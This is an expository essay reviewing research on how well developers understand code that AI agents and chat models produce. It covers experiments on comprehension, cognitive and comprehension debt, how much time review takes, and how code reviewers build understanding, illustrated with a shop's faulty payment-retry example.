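The chat model saved participants about ten minutes of programming but added thirty seconds when they looked for faults. They would have to return to the code about twenty times to lose the time they had saved. This calculation leaves out the faults they missed, and a fault that charged the shop's customers twice would matter more than the ten minutes saved.

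### Remembering a line and understanding it

When the researchers went through the marks with participants, participants said they had spotted 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code by remembering the original line, compared with 34.3% of those they found in the generated code. So part of their advantage on their own code may be that they remembered it better, not that they understood it better. Oertel and colleagues reply that participants who rated their understanding of a solution one point higher (out of five) took about 20% less time per fault. This is some evidence that the task measures comprehension, though people may also rate their understanding higher when they remember the code better.

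The distinction matters for review because the researchers planted the faults after participants had accepted the code, so anyone who remembered the accepted version could notice the change. An agent's own faults are there from the start. The shop's prompting developer has only ever seen `p.retries > MAX_RETRIES`, so remembering the line would make it look right. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how well people notice changes to code they have accepted than about how well they notice an agent's original mistakes.

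Authors may have an advantage there too, for another reason. Five participants thought that the mistakes they made while programming had shown them where to look later. Someone who writes the retry limit by hand may get the boundary wrong, see a test fail, and remember that this is an easy mistake to make. A developer doesn't learn this if an agent makes and corrects the mistake without the developer seeing it.

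The experiment also differs from work with an agent in ways that could make its result too small. Each task required only one method. Participants used a chat window, so they had to supply the context and copy the code into their editor. The model, a version of Qwen3-32B that ran on the researchers' own machine with its reasoning mode off, was weak by 2026 standards. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grading task, its first attempt failed all ten times, so anyone who used it for that task had to engage with the code. An agent that succeeds immediately gives its user less reason to read the code. But the researchers note that a stronger model may write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to understand.

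### When an agent edits the files

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a tool closer to those developers now use. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students had an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject the changes. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt almost all the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

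The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered questions about their own code without access to it, except for snippets in some questions. A language model adapted the questions to each student's code. The researchers checked samples of the questions and found few errors and no sign that one group had easier ones.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
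|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and page elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part of the code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest difference by far was in students' ability to recognise their own code. The agent group scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. But a person can understand code well without being able to tell it from an equivalent version, so this result measures memory more than comprehension. The question about purpose is a better test of comprehension, because students had the snippet in front of them and only had to say what it was for. The agent group still did much worse on it.

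The groups were almost equal at predicting the effect of a change, the ability a reviewer needs most. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a website behaves. The first explanation isn't very convincing, since both groups got a quarter of the questions wrong. The second seems plausible for this task, because students could see the game in a preview while they worked. A preview wouldn't have helped them with the shop's lost reply, which doesn't show up until the bank's and the shop's records disagree.

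The agent group also had more code to understand. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, against 83 in the chatbot group, and 13% of their lines were comments, against 7%. Within the agent group, students with shorter files and fewer comments understood their code better. Some of the extra length was probably unavoidable, because the agent group had implemented more of the game. But one student's agent added styling that nobody had asked for, and code like that gives the developer more to understand without helping with the task.

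### Extending the code without the agent

A developer may not need to remember code if they can still work on it. Balepur and colleagues therefore gave all the students another 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a win for occupying all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. Afterwards, only 16% said they had expected such a task.

The students who had used the agent did about four percentage points better than the chatbot group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the agent group had started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the chatbot group did better. In a further analysis, the agent group gained about 18 points from starting with more accurate code and lost about 20 from understanding it less well.

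This explanation makes sense, but the adjustment has a problem. The accuracy of a student's first version depended partly on which tool the student had. A chatbot user who matched the agent group's accuracy was probably one of the abler or more persistent students, and so was also likely to do well on the extension. The researchers adjusted for scores on a background quiz, which removes part of this bias but perhaps not all. The unadjusted result, which shows neither harm nor benefit, is the fairer guide to what happens when a developer loses access to an agent. The adjusted result still reasonably explains why the two effects might cancel out.

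These findings may not generalise, because the participants were students, the website was small, and GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when the paper appeared. A better agent would probably produce more working features and give its user fewer reasons to look at the code, but nobody has repeated the experiment with one.

### Whether a working change shows that its developer understood it

Before AI assistants, a programmer who successfully changed a system usually understood the relevant parts of it. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025, current version) tested whether this still holds. Fifteen graduate students added two features to a sports web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2, and finished the first part of the task in half the time. Their scores on questions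 about the application hardly changed, at 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without.

Participants whose test results improved more with Copilot didn't improve more in comprehension. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in the first solution Copilot offered, but scored 5 out of 15 on the comprehension questions. When each type of question was analyzed separately, those whose test results improved most tended to do worse at predicting what would happen if part of the code were missing. This pattern wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so it is at most a reason for a larger study.

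Experienced developers can end up in the same position. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten professionals use a Copilot agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen. In sessions of up to two and a quarter hours, they worked through as many as six tasks with a total of 136 tests. After each task, they explained their process and how their solution worked, and the researchers graded the explanation of the solution against the submitted code.

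One participant's code passed 112 tests, but the participant scored 0 out of 14 for the explanations. "I didn't really look at any files," the developer said. Another participant's code passed only 31 tests, but that participant scored 10. Of the other eight, four did fairly well on both measures and four did less well on both. A sample of ten is too small to estimate reliably how common each combination is, but the first result shows that someone with years of professional experience can deliver a large working change and be unable to explain it.

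A team lead who sees only the tests can't tell that developer from the four who could explain their work. In the shop example, the tests pass whether or not the developer who prompted the agent understands the payment code.

### What people did with the tool

In all these studies, some AI users understood their code well, so researchers looked at what they did differently. Among the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study, those who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. Those who accepted everything with one click averaged 66%, and those who let the next prompt accept the changes automatically averaged 62%. Only seven students accepted changes file by file, and they had also scored higher on the background quiz, so their careful reviewing may not have caused the better scores. However, a more rigorous analysis that adjusted for quiz scores pointed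 in the same direction. Even the file-by-file group scored lower than the average chatbot user, which fits the idea that people learn less from reading a change than from writing it.

Prompts showed a similar pattern. In most prompts, students copied the requirements from the task description. Students who translated a requirement into technical terms, by naming the variable and page element to use, averaged 74%, against 65% for those who copied. The two groups had nearly the same background scores. Oertel and colleagues found that participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts, and kept more of the model's code, took longer to find faults. Participants who rated themselves more proficient with language models also took longer. None of these analyses was planned, but formulating a prompt plausibly helps because the developer has to work out details that copying leaves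 undecided. For example, a developer who asks the agent to "skip any payment whose retry count has reached three", rather than just asking for "automatic retries", has already worked out the boundary that the agent later gets wrong.

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, the eight participants with the highest comprehension scores switched from writing code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The lower-scoring participants spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring group. Checking the code may have helped participants understand it, but people who already understand a system may also find it easier to check their work. To find out whether checking causes understanding, researchers would have to assign some participants to check and others not to.

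Among the ten professionals, though, reading code doesn't seem to explain who did well. The four who did well on both measures spent only 1.5% of the session looking at source files. They spent about a quarter of it watching the agent work, and they tried out the running application more than anyone else. The four who did less well on both read more code, though mostly because of one participant. Developers may be able to learn how a change works by following the agent's steps and testing the result. However, part of the score was for describing the process, which someone who watched the agent could do without reading the code.

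Asking an agent to check its own work did not replace reviewing it. The developer who scored 0 for understanding asked the agent for verification in 30% of prompts and rarely reviewed its output. Of the ten developers, the five with the lowest scores asked for verification in 22% of prompts, and the other five in 15%. These differences are small, and the lower-scoring developers may have asked for more checks because they felt lost.

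### Why the experiments disagree

Two other studies give mixed evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had delegated writing code to the AI, according to Oertel and colleagues' summary. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI among 21 people.

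| Experiment | People | What the test was about | Comprehension with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | A method the participant had just produced | Somewhat lower |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | A website the participant had just produced | Much lower, except for predicting changes |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | A library that was new to the participant | Lower |
| *Faster but Not Wiser* | 15 | An existing application that the participant had extended | About the same |
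| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | Program comprehension and coding | No major difference |

Sample size may explain much of the disagreement. The two studies that found no difference are the smallest. Oertel and colleagues only just detected a difference of about 22% with 35 people, each working in every condition. An experiment with 15 or 21 people could easily miss an effect of that size, so the two smaller studies don't establish that there is no difference.

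The questions also differed. Oertel and Balepur's participants answered questions about code they had either written or prompted for, so those who had written it could draw on their memory of doing so. The questions in *Faster but Not Wiser* were largely about functions already in the application, which participants hadn't written in either condition, so using Copilot couldn't take away the advantage of having written the code. Participants could only have learned the answers by exploring the application, and in half an hour they didn't learn much, getting about half the points with or without Copilot.

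This result is relevant to the shop because its worst fault depends on an existing function. A developer who wrote the retry by hand might also have missed the problem in `bank.py`, since people who make changes by hand also read only what they think they need, as Littman's programmers showed. The prompting developer's disadvantage is probably clearest for the lines the agent wrote and less certain for the older code those lines depend on.

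Another possible explanation is that only some participants expected a test. Oertel and Balepur did not tell participants about theirs in advance. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, everyone first worked without Copilot and then answered comprehension questions, so they had reason to expect more questions after the second task, with Copilot. They also knew the application better by then. Either factor could have hidden a loss of comprehension caused by Copilot.

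Some evidence from outside programming suggests that expecting a test reduces the harm that relying on an aid does to memory. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) ran three experiments, with 172 people each, on cognitive offloading, which means using an aid to reduce mental work. People who offloaded more did better on the task but worse on a surprise memory test. When the researchers made people offload but told them about the test, the harm to memory almost disappeared. If this holds for programming, a developer who knows they will have to explain an agent's change may understand it considerably better than one who doesn't. Teams could try this with little effort.

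The average effect can also look small when some people lose a lot of understanding and others lose none. Oertel and colleagues report that Alakmeh's study identified a group of "AI-steered" developers, who performed well only while they had the AI and struggled with comprehension and with applying what they had learned to other tasks. This group is consistent with the studies in which people who delegated most understood least.

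Together, the experiments make it likely that people understand code less well after prompting for it than after writing it. The size of the difference depends on the person and the tool, and none of the experiments measured it in professionals who did comparable work with and without a current agent.

### Authors forget their own code

People forget code they wrote, so comparing a prompting developer with an author can overstate how long an author's understanding lasts. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) asked developers to assess how familiar they still were with their own systems as time passed. Krüger and Hebig later combined such assessments with questions about the systems, which is more reliable because developers may not realise they have forgotten a detail.

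All the comparisons of hand-written and generated code took place in the same session as the programming. They are a fair test for review, because the prompting developer usually has to approve a change soon after the agent finishes it. They are a much poorer guide to maintenance, because even someone who wrote the code may have to work it out again if a fault appears a year later.

Forgetting might narrow the gap between authors and prompting developers, because much of the authors' advantage in these experiments came from remembering exact lines, and people often forget wording before meaning. But the author may still remember why they built the code as they did, while the prompting developer may never have known. In the 2006 Microsoft survey, far fewer developers had serious trouble with their own older code than with other people's, which suggests that authors keep some of their advantage.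 Repeating the fault-finding experiment after three months would show how much of the difference between written and generated code remains.

### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Many writers now describe the missing understanding as a debt. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992, when he compared shipping immature code to borrowing money because the team gains speed now but has more work later. With generated code, the developer postpones understanding it until someone has to correct or extend it.

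Researchers use "cognitive debt" in several ways. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in a study of people writing essays with ChatGPT, where it meant a decline in the writers' mental engagement. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a system, a worry close to Naur's. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), Tavantzis and colleagues define it as the accumulated gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding they need for present or future work. Oertel and colleagues narrow this definition to one person and one task.

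The definition by Tavantzis and colleagues is the most useful for software because it doesn't count all ignorance as debt. If the shop's retry function works and nobody ever changes it, the developer's poor understanding of it does no harm. But this also makes the debt hard to measure, since its size depends on work that nobody has planned yet. Before the shop added retries, a developer who didn't know how `charge` built its key might have seemed to have no debt.

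"Comprehension debt" often means much the same thing. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) use it more narrowly, for understanding that developers knowingly put off while the code works. They interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, mostly at large technology companies, and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt unable to stop and look for it. Another said that people who keep going because the code runs suffer later, when they want to restructure it and don't know where to begin.

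Tavantzis and colleagues, who reviewed what practitioners have written, found that the debt can also build up unnoticed. The two accounts are compatible, but they call for different remedies, because a developer can set aside time to study a function only if they know they don't understand it. People seem to have a rough idea of how well they understand, since their ratings predicted performance in both Oertel's and Balepur's experiments. But about half of Oertel's participants rated the code they wrote and the code they generated the same, and they may have missed a small difference in how well they understood the two.

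The evidence for the debt is weaker than the amount of discussion suggests. Experimenters have measured lost seconds, missed faults and wrong answers after a single session. The evidence for more serious consequences, such as harder maintenance, knowledge scattered across a team and lower productivity, comes from practitioners' accounts. Practitioners are well placed to notice these problems, but they can't easily separate the effects of AI from the usual difficulty of maintaining software under pressure. None of the experiments followed developers long enough to show whether the debt grows over time, as the term implies.

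Some developers avoid this work by giving the maintenance back to an agent. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees has an AI fix bugs, then runs regression tests to check that what worked before still works. In the survey, 54% of respondents thought this effective. Another approach, which 67% thought effective, is to keep the specifications and tests and regenerate the code when it needs to change. Both approaches depend on tests that cover what matters. The shop's tests don't cover lost replies, so an agent could repair or regenerate the retry function many times without anyone discovering the double charge.

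## What understanding costs in time

An agent can write the shop's 400 lines in minutes, but a reviewer needs as long to read them as if a colleague had written them. People often say that programmers spend at least half their working time understanding programs, and they were saying so long before anyone had measured it carefully.

### Where "half the time" came from

*Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out*, written by advocates of the programming tool Glamorous Toolkit, traces this claim to a 1979 textbook by Zelkowitz, Shaw and Gannon. But it quotes the textbook as saying that 67% of development time went on maintenance, and the three didn't explain how they got that figure. Later researchers cite the same book for a different claim, that comprehension takes more than half of maintenance time. If both figures were right, comprehension would take more than a third of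 all development time.

The claim has also changed as people passed it on. *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, 2015) cites a study by Fjeldstad and Hamlen for the claim that comprehension takes half of developers' time, while *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) cites it for half of maintenance time. One of these papers says that participants in a 2006 experiment by Ko, Myers and others spent 35% of their time understanding programs, and the other says they spent it navigating code. Glamorous Toolkit reports that 66% of Microsoft developers called understanding code their biggest problem, but they had said that understanding the rationale behind code was a serious problem.

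### Two attempts to measure it

Minelli and colleagues recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and window changes in Pharo, a programming environment for the language Smalltalk. Eighteen volunteers worked on their own projects for about 197 hours in total, over 738 sessions. Three PhD students supplied more than 85% of the data. Xia and colleagues give the total as over 700 hours, perhaps confusing hours with sessions.

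The researchers grouped the recorded events into bursts, which ended when the developer did nothing for more than a second. They counted three things as understanding: the pauses between bursts, time spent inspecting values in a running program, and mouse movements without a click, which people often make to keep their place while reading. If the developer was inactive for five minutes, they treated the developer as absent and left that time out.

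By this measure, understanding took about 70% of the time. The pauses alone took 65.5%, so during nearly all the time counted as understanding, the developer did nothing that the software could record.

Xia and colleagues used similar rules on a larger scale. They recorded 78 professionals on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies, for two weeks each, including their activity in web browsers and document editors. Pauses of one second to five minutes again counted as comprehension, as did reading web pages, documents and email. They filtered out news, shopping and other sites unrelated to work.

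| | Minelli and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18, including 7 professionals | 78 professionals |
| Hours recorded | 197 | 3,148 |
| Comprehension | 70% | 58% |
| Navigation | 4% | 24% |
| Editing | 5% | 5% |
| Everything else | 22% | 13% |

Xia and colleagues say that readers who regard navigation as part of comprehension can add the two together, which would give 82%. Comprehension in programming tools, where developers mainly read code, took only 20% of the time. Comprehension in web browsers took another 27%, and comprehension in document editors took 10%. The recordings therefore support a figure of 20%, 58% or 82%, depending on what counts as comprehension. Bexell, Söderberg and colleagues wrote in *How Do Developers Approach Their First Bug in an Unfamiliar Code Base?* (2024) that research shows developers spend 50–70% of their time comprehending program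 code. That is too strong, since much of what Xia's developers read wasn't code.

Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones. The share was larger on projects in maintenance (56–64%, depending on the project) than on those still in development (52–59%). But the two highest figures came from maintenance projects in Java, and Java developers spent more time on comprehension overall than C# developers. With only seven projects, it's hard to separate the effect of the phase from the effect of the language.

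### What a pause can hide

A pause shows only that someone has stopped typing and moving the mouse. They may be working out what the code does, but they may also be planning what to write next, waiting for a test to finish or, as Minelli and colleagues point out, checking their phone. Minelli and colleagues thought the error from counting such pauses as understanding would roughly cancel out another error, because programmers probably spent some of their recorded time outside Pharo reading documentation, but they had no measurements to show this. Both studies also miss understanding that people gain away from the screen, for example by asking a colleague.

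Xia and colleagues checked their classification by filming two developers' screens for four hours each and asking the developers to label what they had been doing. The totals from the labels and the classification agreed to within about a quarter of a percentage point. This supports the classification of bursts of activity, but two people is a tiny sample, and a video of a still screen can't show what someone was thinking about.

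They also looked at 200 sessions in which developers spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. The most common cause was missing or insufficient comments (46%), followed by having to refine web searches and browse the results (42%). Five of the ten developers they interviewed said unfamiliarity with the business slowed them down, but the researchers didn't assign that cause to any of the 200 sessions. It may be hard to see in a recording, because if the shop's reviewer doesn't know that banks can lose replies, they will still appear to be reading normally.

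Neither study tested whether the developers understood what they were looking at. Someone can look at `charge` for ten minutes and still not know why its key includes the time.

Editing took about 5% of developers' time in both studies, not counting the pauses between bursts of typing. An agent that did all the typing and nothing else would save only that 5%. An agent that doubles a developer's output must therefore save time mostly on searching, reading and thinking, which is also how developers get to know the code.

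### How fast a reviewer can read

These studies cover everything programmers do at a computer, so they don't show how long a particular review should take. Research on inspections, in which someone reads code to find defects, is more relevant. A long-standing industry guideline is to read about 200 lines an hour.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested how the speed of a review affects the share of defects that reviewers remove. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers using the Personal Software Process, in which people log their time and defects and review their own work. Review speed made a significant difference even after they allowed for developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, code reviews found more than half of the defects.

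This supports the guideline, but careful reviewers can still miss a large share of defects at the recommended pace. These reviewers were reading their own code, so someone reading a stranger's code at the same pace would probably find fewer defects.

The professionals in Pennington's first experiment also worked at 200 lines an hour, and they got about a third of the questions about the code's purpose wrong. So a reviewer who keeps to the guideline may still have a poor idea of what a change is for, unless the description explains it.

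### A simple cost model

A rough way to estimate the cost of a review is to separate the time it takes to learn about the surrounding system from the time it takes to read the change:

**review time = context-building time + changed lines ÷ reading rate**

Suppose a pull request has 600 changed lines and the reviewer already knows the context, so that context-building takes no time. At 200 lines an hour, the review takes 600 ÷ 200 = 3 hours. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on it reads about 67 lines, or 11% of the change. These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement of what reviewers do, and they depend heavily on the reading rate:

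| Lines per hour | Time to read 600 lines | Lines read in 20 minutes | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 hours | 33 | 6% |
| 200 | 3 hours | 67 | 11% |
| 400 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 133 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 36 minutes | 333 | 56% |

A reviewer who read all 600 lines in 20 minutes would be going at 1,800 lines an hour, or one line every two seconds. The shop's 400 lines would take two hours at the recommended rate. Reading them all in four minutes would mean going at 6,000 lines an hour.

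Learning the context leaves even less time to read the changed lines. If the reviewer spends 10 of the 20 minutes finding out how the shop handles payments, then at 200 lines an hour they have time to read only 33 lines. But those 10 minutes may be the most useful part of the review, because the code that causes the double charge is in `bank.py`, which the diff doesn't change. A reviewer who measured progress by the share of the diff they had read would have a reason to skip that file.

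The time people need to build context varies much more than the number of lines they have to read. Someone who maintains `bank.py` may need almost none. The developer who prompted for the code may need less time than another reviewer. This is consistent with Oertel's experiment, where participants found faults about twice as fast in code they had prompted for as in code they had never seen. For a newcomer to a large system, building context has no obvious end.

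The model also treats all lines alike, which is clearly wrong. A reviewer can safely skim a renamed variable or a list of test data, but should slow to well below 200 lines an hour for a call that moves money. So a 20-minute review that covers 11% of the lines could be good if the reviewer picks the right 11%, but they have to choose those lines before reading the rest.

### Twice as many pull requests

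Agents give reviewers more lines to review in the same number of hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

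The company roughly met its target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 to 61 lines.

If developers had spent the same total time on review as before, each pull request would have received about 52% less time (1 ÷ 2.09 = 48% of the earlier amount). He and colleagues also report that the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, which would mean 50% less time for each. The number of lines each developer changed rose to about 2.4 times the earlier number, so with total review time constant, each line would have received about 58% less.

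He and colleagues didn't measure any of these reductions. They recorded when a review started and when the pull request was merged or closed, but not how long anyone spent reading. Total review time may have grown, since developers were active on about one more day a month and did more outside their usual hours. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Reviewers may have read them more carefully, or only left them waiting longer.

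What He and colleagues did measure suggests that the company didn't spread the loss of attention evenly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with each reviewer having a fairly fixed amount of time for careful review. But an approval without comment doesn't prove that the review was shallow, because a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say. AI-authored pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than comparable pull requests by the same author, so reviewers don't seem to have given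 less attention to AI-authored code in particular.

The company's decisions explain part of the change. Late in the study, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers also had a public target for merged pull requests, which gave them a reason to approve code quickly regardless of who wrote it. An organisation without such a target might see a smaller fall in human review.

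*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller change in a larger dataset, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Among pull requests without signs of AI, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%. The share for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds. The researchers take this as a sign of reduced attention. That is plausible, but comments per line would also fall if code became wordier or automated reviewers raised the obvious points first.

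The need to learn context may also help explain why the company in He's study gained more in newer code. Developers who adopted AI opened about 44% more pull requests in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase wasn't statistically significant. Older code tends to have more history that a developer has to learn before changing it safely. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

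### What a steady revert rate shows

He and colleagues found no sudden increase in bad changes getting through, though one might expect more of them if reviewers understood much less. The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and so did the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change.

The merge rate is weak evidence, because a team that reviews less strictly will merge more of the code it receives, whatever its quality. Reverts are better evidence, because they happen after a change has been in use. If the added pull requests had been full of obvious faults, the company would probably have had to revert many of them. The result counts against the view that less human review quickly leads to a lot of broken code.

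It is much weaker evidence of whether anyone understood the changes. Tests and automated reviewers can stop a fault without any person knowing how the code works. Human reviewers may also have caught few of these faults even before their time was cut, in which case cutting it would have little effect on reverts.

He and colleagues counted how many pull requests were reverts, not how many AI-authored changes someone later undid. Reverts fell as a share of pull requests even though reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, because all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Teams also often repair a fault with a new change rather than undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times the earlier level, faster than any other type, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. After allowing for how busy developers were,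 they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but they couldn't link a fix to the change that had made it necessary.

A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and trace it to a particular change. The double charge looks like a successful retry in the shop's records, so the team might learn of it only when a customer complained weeks later. They would then probably change how `charge` builds its key and keep the retries. The pull request would count as merged and never reverted, even though nobody who approved it understood how it affected the older code.

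## How reviewers limit what they try to understand

A maintainer who misunderstands a program usually finds out when their change doesn't work, which gives them a reason to keep reading. Reviewers lack this reason because they can approve a change with one click even if they have misunderstood it completely.

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis calls this reason a "control gate" and says it is missing when someone reviews an AI-generated change that has already passed its tests. Reviewers then have to judge for themselves how well they understand the code. Spinellis thinks junior programmers are most at risk, because making that judgment takes much the same skill as understanding the code.

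Editing exposes misunderstandings that stop the new code from working, but it can leave others in place for years. The programmer in Letovsky and Soloway's study who copied the counter line had misunderstood it, and the only result was that the program sometimes saved the database needlessly.

A reviewer can also approve a colleague's change without understanding it, but the colleague probably had to understand most of it to write it. An agent's change may reach the reviewer without anyone having understood it.

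### Other checks on a careless reviewer

Failing tests, discussions with the author and the prospect of blame can all make reviewers more careful. A failing test shows that something is wrong, and investigating it teaches the reviewer about the code. But Spinellis is writing about changes that have passed their tests, and a passing test looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change. Passing tests may even make reviewers less careful. Spinellis cites research on automation bias, which found that people who receive automated recommendations are more likely to accept wrong ones and less likely to notice problems the system missed. The shop's lost reply is a problem that the tests missed.

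Talking to the author is a better check, because a mistaken question or objection reveals what the reviewer has misunderstood. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that Microsoft reviewers often asked authors for clarification, going to see them in person 20% to 40% of the time. Reviewers' questions are common enough that *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) could use 900 review comments to study what reviewers need to know. However, reviewers ask only when they notice that they are confused, so one who wrongly believes that `charge` is safe to call twice has no reason to ask about it.

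Blame gives people a reason to be careful, but it comes only after a mistake is found. Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability among colleagues as something like a social contract. When a language model reviewed their code, they still felt responsible, but to their own standards rather than to their peers. The study covered AI as a reviewer, not an author, so it doesn't show how responsible people feel when they approve an agent's change.

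*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes review as a way to distribute responsibility within a team, but distributing responsibility could also dilute it. If a change causes a double charge and a customer complains two months later, the developer who prompted for the change and the reviewer who approved it can each blame the other. Even if the reviewer accepts the blame, they learn what they misunderstood too late to help that customer.

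Spinellis is therefore right that reviewers lack an immediate, objective check on their understanding. They do have other checks, but must still decide for themselves how much they need to understand.

### Why reviewers find fewer defects than they hope

Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft as they reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They hadn't planned to ask about understanding, but many interviewees called it their main challenge. When interviewees complained about a lack of time, the researchers could always trace the complaint to the time it took to understand the change. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, also concluded that understanding was the main challenge for reviewers.

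The programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code (44% did). But only 78 of the 570 review comments (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused parts. Sixty-five of the defect comments were about logical errors, mostly simple ones, and only six were about high-level problems.

Bacchelli and Bird explain this by how much understanding each kind of comment requires. The programmers said finding defects took the most understanding, clearly more than suggesting improvements. A reviewer can suggest a better name for `p` without knowing anything about banks. This explanation is believable, but the changes may simply have contained more untidy code than defects. Because the researchers counted comments, they also couldn't tell how many defects reviewers had missed.

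In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said people who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. One wrote that even after a much longer review of unfamiliar code, "understanding isn't very deep". These are opinions from one company in 2012, but they agree with the older experiments on how prior knowledge helps a reader.

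### How ten experienced reviewers worked

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed ten reviewers over video to study how they come to understand a change. Most had reviewed code for many years, and the researchers chose them largely because colleagues had recommended them as great reviewers. The reviewers thought aloud as they reviewed 25 human-written changes from their own queues at work or in open-source projects. The changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines, with a median of 176.

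The researchers built on Letovsky's model, in which a reader combines what they know with what they find, to produce the Code Review Comprehension Model. It has three main phases:

1. **Context building.** The reviewer finds out what the change is for and how complicated it looks. They used the title and description in 21 of the 25 reviews and the team's list of reported issues in 11. In a fifth of the sessions they also had to consult other pull requests.
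2. **Code inspection.** The reviewer reads the code, reads and answers other people's comments, and sometimes runs the changed program. Four of the 25 reviews included this kind of testing.
3. **Decision.** The reviewer approves the change, asks for more work or leaves comments without a verdict. They stop when they have checked what they consider necessary and reached the level of understanding they wanted.

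Reviewers began with context building in 23 reviews and skipped it in the other two because they already knew the background. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) found a similar sequence in 34 reviews by ten other people, who first asked about the purpose and context of the change, then alternated between understanding the code and assessing it. Both studies are small and use much the same method, so they can share its weaknesses, but their agreement makes it less likely that the phases come from Letovsky's model rather than from what the reviewers did.

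The most important addition to Letovsky's model is that reviewers compare the change with two imagined ones. The expected solution is what they think the author probably did. For example, one reviewer read that a change would count how often the program loaded a certain kind of data on demand. The reviewer guessed that it would keep a count for each request and log it, and then found code that did so. The ideal solution is what the reviewer thinks the author should have done. Reviewers don't always imagine either solution, and they may accept a change that falls short of their ideal if it solves the problem without causing new ones.

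The two comparisons can lead to different results in the shop. A reviewer who expects a loop that waits and tries again will find one in the pull request. If their ideal solution also uses the same key for every attempt at a payment, they would notice that none of the nine files does this. A reviewer who compares the change only with what they expected has no reason to look for the key. One of the ten said of a change, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it."

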